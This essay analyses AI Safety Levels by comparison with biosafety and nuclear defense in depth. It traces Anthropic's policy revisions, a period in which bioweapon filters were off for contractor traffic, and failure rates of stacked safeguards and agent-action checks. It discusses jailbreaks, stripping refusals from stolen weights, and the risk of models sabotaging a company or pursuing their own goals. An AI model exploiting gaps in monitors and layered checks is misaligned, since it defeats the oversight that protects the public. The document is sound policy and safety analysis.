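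A level can go down in biosafety too, as it did for West Nile virus. Version 1.0 let a model drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defenses improved, for example against biological attacks. It also let a model drop if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, because Anthropic measured risk against what search engines and textbooks already offered. Vaniver thought companies could easily get around this baseline and suggested fixing it at what search engines offered in, say, 2021. The worry in the discussion below the post was that a company whose model leaked a dangerous fact would gain if the same fact got out another way.

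### Knowing what is in the tube

Vaniver pointed out that the designers of the biosafety levels could name real pathogens for each tier, whereas the tiers for AI were bound to be speculative. A laboratory that orders a culture of tuberculosis bacteria can look up the recommended level, but Anthropic had no similar catalogue for AI.

Testing a model does not fully solve this, because it can prove that an ability is present but not that it is absent. If a model fails to plan an attack, it may be unable to, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), published on Tech Policy Press, argues that red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and imagination. Attackers may have more of both. Kasirzadeh treats an ASL as a measurement of something nobody can observe directly. Such a measurement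 should track the real risk, and different assessors should arrive at the same level, but version 1.0 gave little reason to be confident of either. Anthropic also tested its models one at a time, while an attacker could combine several that were each safe alone.

AI models' abilities also grow gradually. *E. coli* and Marburg virus are different organisms, but there may be no clear line between a model that is almost useful to a terrorist and one that is slightly useful. Anthropic had to draw a line anyway, and it conceded in a 2025 revision that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

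Vaniver's most practical objection was that Anthropic might discover it had an ASL-3 model while its security was still at ASL-2, because it treated a new model as ASL-2 until tests showed otherwise. The CDC made a similar discovery in 2014, when it learned that its BSL-2 laboratories had been handling live anthrax. A sudden pause in training could also alert thieves that there was something worth stealing. Vaniver thought it safer to presume the stricter level until the tests were done, and noted that samples from outer space are treated as BSL-4 by default.

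A commenter replied that the safety buffer already dealt with this, because if the tests trigger early enough, ASL-3 security will be in place before the model is dangerous. The commenter considered making the tests sensitive enough an engineering problem. Vaniver answered that some model would still cross the threshold while the company was at ASL-2, and asked what Anthropic should do if its own researchers put the chance of that at 10 percent for the next fourfold increase. Version 1.0 does not settle the question. Anthropic promised to forecast each model's abilities before training it, but only to inform executives and the board, and the forecasts did not commit the company to anything.

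Hospital laboratories also often open samples before they know what is in them, but once they identify the organism, they can look up how to handle it. AI developers have no equally reliable way to identify what a model can do.

### Keeping a pathogen in and selling a model

Only the containment half of the ASLs has a real counterpart in biosafety. A BSL-4 laboratory is meant to keep pathogens from getting out, but Anthropic makes its money by letting people use its models. The biosafety manual has no procedure for giving the public access to Marburg virus, and no such procedure would be safe. The deployment half is closer to product testing, and Anthropic itself compared the policy to the testing that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers do before a sale. The company also promised to require by contract that distributors of its models adopt similar safety measures.

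Biosafety levels are also meant mainly to prevent accidents, such as a spill or a needlestick, while ASL-3 is meant mainly to stop thieves and malicious users, who will look for weaknesses and change their methods when one fails. This makes it harder to write precise rules. An inspector can check that a laboratory has two sets of self-closing doors, but it is much harder to check that criminals are "unlikely" to steal a model. Stelling and colleagues, who graded a later version of the policy, found that Anthropic described its ASL-3 security more through broad outcomes and examples than through precise controls. Anthropic can reasonably argue that a fixed list of controls may soon be out of date, but broad outcomes give an outside inspector less to check.

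Staff also have different motives. David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that laboratory researchers generally accept safety protocols because the protocols protect them. An engineer who secures a model badly is no more likely to be hurt than anyone else.

Nobody can recall a pathogen that has escaped and spread, or model weights that have been stolen. But doctors can isolate patients and sometimes vaccinate the people around them, and some outbreaks die out. Stolen weights are a computer file, which a thief can copy perfectly and run in private. The thief can also remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic assumed that this would almost certainly cost less than 1 percent of the cost of the original training, so it based the ASL-3 threshold on what a model could do with its refusals removed. Deleting the weights, the last resort in version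 1.0, works only if nobody else has a copy. For the same reason, Anthropic thought that a developer that published the weights of an ASL-3 model might be unable to pass the red-teaming requirement.

Manheim concluded that the differences between biological risk and AI risk matter more than the similarities. A commenter objected that it makes no sense to ask whether two things are alike overall, because a difference undermines an analogy only if the argument depends on that feature. Manheim agreed that careful comparisons can help, but opposed sweeping claims like AI "needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". The commenter is right about how to judge an analogy, but Manheim may be right that people rarely take such care. People also cannot tell from a name like "AI Safety Level" which features it refers to.

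### Who assigns the level

Anthropic decided which level each of its models belonged to, much as laboratories mostly choose their own biosafety level. But the CDC and NIH write the biosafety manual, and a federal program can refuse permission to work with the most dangerous agents. Anthropic also wrote the levels, designed the tests and judged whether it had followed its own rules.

Anthropic did set up some checks within its own governance. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. The Responsible Scaling Officer would report to both every quarter and list any failures. Before reaching ASL-3, Anthropic would also create a way for employees to report violations anonymously. It mentioned external audits of its safety measures only in its early sketch of ASL-4. The October 2024 rewrite still left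 the decision inside the company. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that the procedure still amounted to little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding, and asked for strong third-party audits.

Kasirzadeh was especially worried about false negatives, where a developer gives a dangerous model too low a level and releases it with weak safeguards. Anthropic's policy specified no penalty for this. Kasirzadeh suggested linking a developer's financial obligations to how accurately it classifies its models, and having outside panels refine the criteria.

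One commenter on Vaniver's post, who had worked in BSL-3 laboratories, thought biosafety was a good metaphor but objected that the commitments were voluntary and that policymakers could point to them to look active without doing anything. California and the European Union still legislated later, though the commitments may have delayed or weakened the laws.

### The case for starting with a rough version

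Kasirzadeh also criticized the lack of definitions for ASL-4 and above, because the standard could keep changing and a developer could put off the hardest safeguards. An endless series of levels also suggests that safeguards can always keep up with capabilities, which nobody has shown. Vaniver similarly feared that the scheme might handle the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 well, persuading everyone that it worked, and then fail at the step to ASL-4.

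The main reply to critics is that waiting would have been worse. Karnofsky (2024), who disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, made this case in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argued that other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, and that AI was moving too fast to wait that long. Nobody could study how a dangerous model helps a terrorist until such a model existed, and by then the risk might already be serious. He concluded that companies should publish rough commitments early, try them out and improve them, as they do with their products. In his view, critics who demand rigor are comparing these commitments with something that does not exist. He suggested they ask instead how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open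 questions it lists.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the levels were speculative. A rough ASL-3 standard in 2023 gave Anthropic's security team something to work toward, and Amodei told the summit that several teams had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting it in time. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about who decides, because an outside body can check a rough standard too. Karnofsky himself listed one option for governments as laws that require third-party audits but leave the details to companies.

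Revision can also remove commitments. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below it, saying the promise added needless complexity. Dropping it may have been sensible, but the promise was Anthropic's original answer to the worry about undefined levels.

### The same labels with a regulator attached

Six weeks after Anthropic published its policy, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) showed how the levels might look as law. It appeared on October 30, two days before the AI summit in Britain. The nonprofit used Anthropic's labels and, for the first three levels, copied its descriptions of capabilities almost word for word, but it had public authorities make the decisions that Anthropic's policy left to the company.

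| Level | What puts a model there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful risk of catastrophe | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities | The developer registers with a national authority | National authorities audit the model's safety |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, some autonomy, or 10²⁶ operations of computing | A national authority approves the safety plan | National authorities approve a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
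| ASL-4 | The potential to match human experts at all economically valuable mental work, or 10²⁷ operations | An international agency approves the safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof that the model meets safety requirements |

The computing triggers avoid part of the measurement problem because regulators can count operations before they know what a model can do. A developer therefore could not keep a very large model at a low level by testing it badly. But the amount of computing is only a crude guide to danger, and the institute let the international agency adjust the figures as methods improved.

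The institute modeled its approvals on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. A developer would have to convince government-appointed experts that its model was safe. The institute wanted an immediate pause on every system that fell short of the rules, lasting until the rules were in force. The United Nations Security Council would have to approve ASL-4 systems until the international agency existed.

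The institute scored 17 proposals for governing AI on 12 criteria. Anthropic's policy met five and the institute's own met eleven, as might be expected because the institute chose the criteria. The criteria still show how the two schemes differ. Anthropic's policy did not meet those for registration, outside audits, the burden of proof and liability, while the American regulators of medicines, aviation and nuclear power, which the institute included for comparison, met all four.

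Legal authority does not make the technical problems easier. At ASL-4, a developer would have to prove mathematically that its model was aligned with human values and that nobody could remove its kill switch. The switch would also have to let the authorities shut down any copies. Anthropic had written a month earlier that positive evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", so in 2023 the ASL-4 requirements would have been a ban in practice. The institute seems to have accepted this, because it wanted companies to stop training ever-larger models until they met the standards.

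The proposal differs greatly from Anthropic's policy on most of the five enforcement questions. Public authorities would decide what counted as safe enough, check the models and could refuse permission. Developers of any model above ASL-1 would be liable for harm it contributed to, even if someone had stolen the weights. But the institute set no penalty for breaking the rules when no harm followed. Developers would also have to report incidents to the national authority, but the institute did not say who would investigate them.

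## How the AI Safety Levels changed from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The early revisions brought the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) closer to biosafety levels in some ways, but in February 2026 Anthropic stopped using levels to plan for future models. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8 and still applied in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had reached the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

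### Separate scales for hazard and precautions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used "ASL" for both models and safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the term only for safeguards and introduced capability thresholds to describe dangerous abilities. This brought the policy closer to the practice of biologists, who use separate scales for organisms and laboratories.

Anthropic also began to adjust safeguards to how a model was used, as laboratories adjust the biosafety level to the procedure. An ASL-3 model open to the general public still had to withstand intensive red-teaming. For safety testing, internal use and sufficiently trusted customers, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead.

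Other changes gave outside checkers fewer specifics to check. Version 2.0 described the results that ASL-3 safeguards should achieve and let Anthropic choose how to achieve them. The company would argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early. These changes moved the ASLs further from the biosafety manual, which specifies doors, ventilation and cabinets.

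Anthropic removed one of the two routes to ASL-3. If a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically apply ASL-3. It had decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, was not dangerous enough to require ASL-3. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, and that threshold became important two years later.

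Along with version 2.0, Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area it had not designed them around the promised sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic judged that the risk from these lapses was minimal, which is plausible for the three-day delay. But it resolved several of the problems by relaxing its own rules, which a laboratory that misses its annual BSL-3 check cannot do. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the buffer.

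Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic more room to lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. Version 1.0 had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in version 2.0 allowed it whenever another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments had become conditional in principle, although many readers thought they were firm.

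### Activating ASL-3

In March 2025, Anthropic replaced its promise to define each level in advance with a promise to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, and split the threshold for AI research into two. The framework was becoming a list of separate dangers rather than a series of levels. The biosafety manual also has entries for individual organisms, but each entry refers to one of four existing levels.

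Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, changed a footnote to narrow the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees would be able to steal the weights. For AI research, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which involves no theft.

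This reasoning is sound for those threats, but an employee needs to copy the weights only once. The select agent rules, which include FBI checks, are stricter about insiders. The timing was also awkward, since Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that May. The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' messages and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. Its published security plans included requiring several people to authorize access to the model's weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders. These controls are as concrete as the doors and cabinets of a BSL-3 laboratory, but Anthropic had published the plans as "non-binding descriptions".

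Anthropic later cited ASL-3 as the policy's main success because having to comply had pushed its teams to build better classifiers at a reasonable cost. This is fair evidence that a written standard can change a company's behavior even without outside enforcement.

### Why Anthropic stopped defining levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite dated February 24, moved the levels into an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". Anthropic still uses the term "ASL" for safeguards already in place, chiefly ASL-3. For future models, it now considers a specific list of controls "overly rigid", a phrase still in version 3.4. It instead asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is contained, which is closer to the safety cases used in other industries.

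Anthropic had found it hard to tell when a model had crossed one of its thresholds. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. The company had hoped to use clear threshold crossings to persuade governments and competitors to act, and ambiguous results made that harder.

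The same difficulty arose with AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two research thresholds, fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and this obligation, keeping only the higher threshold. Anthropic still did the work for Opus 4.6, publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk as it had promised at an earlier launch.

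Security was a more practical obstacle. RAND, an American research organization, has a scale for the protection of model weights. Its highest standard, SL5, is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking organizations. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects a company would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

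Williams and Freund identify competition as Anthropic's main reason. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would help by the time the higher levels mattered, but it found that politics had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth.

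American anthrax laboratories do not have this problem because they all have to follow the same federal rules, so none can gain an advantage by leaving out a safeguard. Anthropic's argument therefore explains well why voluntary levels are fragile, but it supports regulation at least as strongly as it supports weaker promises. Williams and Freund agree that the competitive problem is real but think Anthropic did less to get stronger rules than its own argument implied it should.

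### What replaced them

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has kept its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what competitors do, separate from its recommendations for the industry. The recommendations describe what would keep the risk low if every relevant developer followed them, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone.

Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans differ most over security. One threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. For such models, Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4, one step below SL5, which would protect the weights against thieves working for states. But it plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more kinds of use.

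The difference already mattered in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system somewhat more capable than its released Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objected that the company still protected its weights only at ASL-3, which does not cover attacks by states.

Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the weaker promises. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work, and Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that competitors'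 models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. As late as version 2.2, the company had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the world, and a report in which the company calls the risk too high and then defends the release will not have the same effect.

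Williams and Freund became more positive on closer reading. They argued that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would either have honored it and fallen behind, or used the escape clause and had a reason to play down how much risk its models added. They preferred an open retreat to either of these. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because the safeguards would be so costly. An Anthropic employee conceded in a forum post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that the earlier versions had easily given the impression that the company was binding itself to them, although it had always been able to revise them.

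Openness is better than a promise that nobody will keep, but Anthropic had other options. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain ability. Neither would have depended on competitors. They also observe that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

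Later versions partly addressed this. In April 2026, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto the choice of reviewers. An outside firm must also check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

Version 3.3, in May, instead narrowed the threshold for novel biological weapons. It had covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covered only those that could "functionally substitute" for rare human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company reported in August that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The narrower wording may describe the real danger better, and the biosafety manual's editors have relaxed recommendations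 too. But those editors work for public agencies and do not run the laboratories that benefit, whereas Anthropic changed a threshold for its own models. thezvi now expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would prefer that they honor it even then.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it uses the results to improve the models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed that the ASL-3 classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

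The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the conversations never reached Anthropic's systems for detecting misuse. Finding them later required going back to the raw transcripts. The vendors that supplied the contractors also vetted them, and many vendors could not have kept out even relatively unskilled attackers. Anthropic concluded that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job testing its models. Shortly before it gave thousands of contractors unfiltered access, Anthropic had justified the narrower security standard in version 2.2 by saying that the main danger was many people using a model without filters.

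To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from contractors it had asked to attack the model as a test. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations contained information that could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes.

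Given the review's result, a disaster is unlikely, but that result depends heavily on how well one AI model identified the dangerous conversations. Anthropic came to think it more likely that similar gaps existed elsewhere. It also corrected its February Risk Report, which had not considered the contractor platforms, and raised the risk rating for that period from "very low" to "low".

Neither The Next Web nor thezvi identifies who noticed the gap. Also in April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their work. These models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The tip may have led Anthropic to look at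 the missing filters, but this is only a guess based on the dates.

The public learned of the lapse from the August report, about four months after the lapse ended. Anthropic's policy requires it to share each Risk Report with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. The published accounts mention no notice to a public authority, no outside investigation and no penalty. By contrast, Texas A&M lost its permission to work with select agents and paid $1 million after it hid an infection for a year.

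The comparison favors Anthropic in one respect, because it published its own failure while Texas A&M reported only under outside pressure. thezvi had doubted that Risk Reports would be useful, but changed his mind because this one revealed so many embarrassing mistakes that the company could have hidden. He also noted how long the mistakes had lasted. Without an inspector, readers cannot tell whether they have seen most of the failures or only the ones that Anthropic found and chose to publish.

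### Reaching the AI-research threshold

Anthropic's remaining threshold for AI research is an early warning of runaway progress, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is doubling the normal pace of progress.

For example, if a company triples both its computing and the efficiency of its methods in a normal year, the combined increase is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This is a much higher bar than doubling each researcher's output, since progress does not necessarily double when the amount of work does.

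Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The threshold also requires that automated research plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

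The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed that section unredacted and thought the public version understated the pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the report's private figures to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

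On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the amendment, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

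Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. In another filing that month, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had occurred. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected. It also kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts, saying they could help other developers.

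The policy now calls for several projects, most of which are also goals in the Roadmap. Anthropic plans ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical AI development at the company and uses AI to search the records for suspicious behavior by people or models. The other projects are systematic tests of its models' goals and an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bounty program combined. Anthropic had described these as projects to complete by the time it reached the threshold. In August, thezvi judged that it was not close to finishing all of them.

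Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. It is unclear whether this requirement applies yet, because the November finding is based on future models and the rule applies only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold.

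The threshold requires Anthropic to delay development or release in only two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that meets the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at this level have contained the risk, it must wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither rule requires a delay in the most worrying case, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

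Under its 2023 commitment, Anthropic had to pause if its own safeguards weren't ready, except in an extreme emergency. Under the current rules, whether it has to pause also depends on what other companies are doing. Version 1.0 had no threshold for AI research, so nobody can say exactly what it would have required in November 2026.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Amodei presented the company's steps as voluntary examples of what he wanted legislation to require. Version 3.1 of the RSP allows Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks it should, but neither of the two rules about competitors was the reason for this delay.

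## Defense in depth, from reactors to AI safeguards

The software flag that turned off Anthropic's filters for contractors also turned off the logging, so one mistake removed two layers of protection. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is the main weakness of defense in depth, which uses several successive layers to protect against one accident.

### Barriers and levels in a reactor

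*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out the classic version of the idea. A water-cooled reactor typically has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the outside world. The first is the solid fuel, which holds much of the material in place. Around it are the metal cladding of the fuel rods, the vessel and pipes that contain the cooling water, and the containment building.

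Fuel that loses its cooling can melt and damage the barriers one after another, so engineers add levels of equipment and procedures to protect them. Early reactors generally had three levels. After studies of severe accidents and the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry added measures for accidents worse than the designers had planned for, which brought the total to five.

| Level | Aim | Main means |
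|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Control systems and surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety systems and accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Additional measures and accident management |
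| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant, led by public authorities |

If one level fails, the next takes over. This works only if the same cause does not defeat both levels, so the IAEA group calls independence between levels "a key element". It also warns that a plant should not keep running with one level missing just because the others still work, and that its owners may not use their plans for managing an accident to excuse a poor design. The group is advisory, but national regulators can turn its principles into license conditions. In 2024 it still described defense in depth as fundamental to every type of nuclear installation.

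Fires, floods and earthquakes are especially dangerous because they can start an accident and also disable the equipment for controlling it. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup diesel generators. Engineers try to keep a single cause from disabling several systems by putting duplicates in separate places and using different designs for the same job. Two identical pumps protect a plant if one wears out, but a design fault could stop both. Independent layers are not feasible for a few failures, such as a sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, so engineers rely on better materials, regular inspections and wider safety margins instead.

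James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, came up with the best-known illustration of defense in depth. Each protection is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up. In Reason's version, the holes also open, close and move. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the illustration to AI and describe the worst case, in which every slice has its holes in the same places, so the whole stack protects no better than a single slice.

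### The layers around an AI model

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defense in depth as one of five core principles. OpenAI takes the approach from fields such as aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, and writes that all the layers "would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". Training provides some layers by teaching the model safety values, how to handle conflicting instructions and how to resist manipulation. Others surround the model, including monitoring after release, searches of public sources and information security. According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind also appeals to defense in depth when it explains how it will prevent misuse. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, from classifiers to protection of the weights, are also layered.

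*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) includes a Swiss cheese diagram for AI, with slices for training, deployment and the period after deployment. A request for help with a weapon could meet several safeguards in turn. The developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, so that the model knows less about the subject, and has probably trained the model to refuse. One filter can block the request before the model answers, and another can block the answer. A monitor can flag an account whose requests look harmful when read together, and staff can then close the account. If the model works as an agent, taking actions on a computer, the developer can also confine it to a sandbox (a closed-off environment) or have a person approve risky steps.

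The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, lists a weakness for each of these safeguards. Filtering training data is error-prone, human raters reward flattering answers, content filters miss some attacks, and people who supervise an AI system tend to trust it too much. Because no single safeguard is reliable, the review concludes that developers may need defense in depth to prevent certain harms.

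These safeguards roughly cover the IAEA's first four levels. OpenAI's list has no clear counterpart to the fifth, in which public authorities prepare for a release that the plant fails to stop.

Any one threat also faces fewer layers than the lists suggest. A thief copying the weights does not have to get past refusals or filters, and good security does not stop a paying customer from tricking the model. A successful theft would also be what nuclear engineers call a common cause of failure, because it would put the model beyond the reach of the developer's filters, monitoring and power to close accounts all at once.

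### What the arithmetic assumes

The chapter on layered defenses in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's value depends on how often it fails at the same time as the others.

Suppose three layers each miss 1 attack in 100. If they fail independently, the probability that an attack gets past all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

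Now suppose that 5 percent of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three, such as a type of attack that none of their designers thought of. That cause lets through 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of attacks, or 1 in 2,000. Misses from other causes coincide in all three layers for less than one attack in a million. Joint failure is now about 500 times as likely, although each layer still misses only 1 attack in 100 when tested alone. Reliability engineers call the 5 percent share the beta factor.

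A fourth layer with the same blind spot would leave the result at about 1 in 2,000. Reducing the shared part from 5 percent to 1 percent would improve it to about 1 in 10,000. A developer with three similar filters should therefore look for a different kind of safeguard before adding another filter. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which ten techniques each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always coincide.

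The number of attempts also matters, because a tiny risk per attempt can become a large risk for a product with many users. If each of a million independent attempts has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. At 1 in 2,000, the probability reaches about 63 percent after only 2,000 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is not a forecast for any real model. Someone who repeats a failed request will probably fail again, someone who learns from each failure will do better, and a watchful developer may close the account.

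Independence also makes a system easier to test. A few thousand trials can check that a layer misses about 1 attack in 100, but checking a one-in-a-million failure rate takes millions of trials. The IAEA group similarly argues that when a reactor's levels are independent, each part needs to be only moderately reliable, and engineers can compare its failure rate with past experience. Otherwise, each part has to be far more reliable, and there is too little experience to prove that it is. The group lists common-cause effects and software reliability among the things that are hard to quantify. AI safeguards have both problems, so an estimate of a very low failure rate for a whole stack will usually depend on an assumption of independence that still needs testing.

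### How much AI safeguards overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested that assumption on five checks that allow or block actions an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. Yang used 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text. The other four were AI judges, language models that evaluated each action.

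Two judges each missed 10.5 percent of the actions. Together they would have missed 1.1 percent if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2 percent. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4 percent, more than either judge. Yet the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent.

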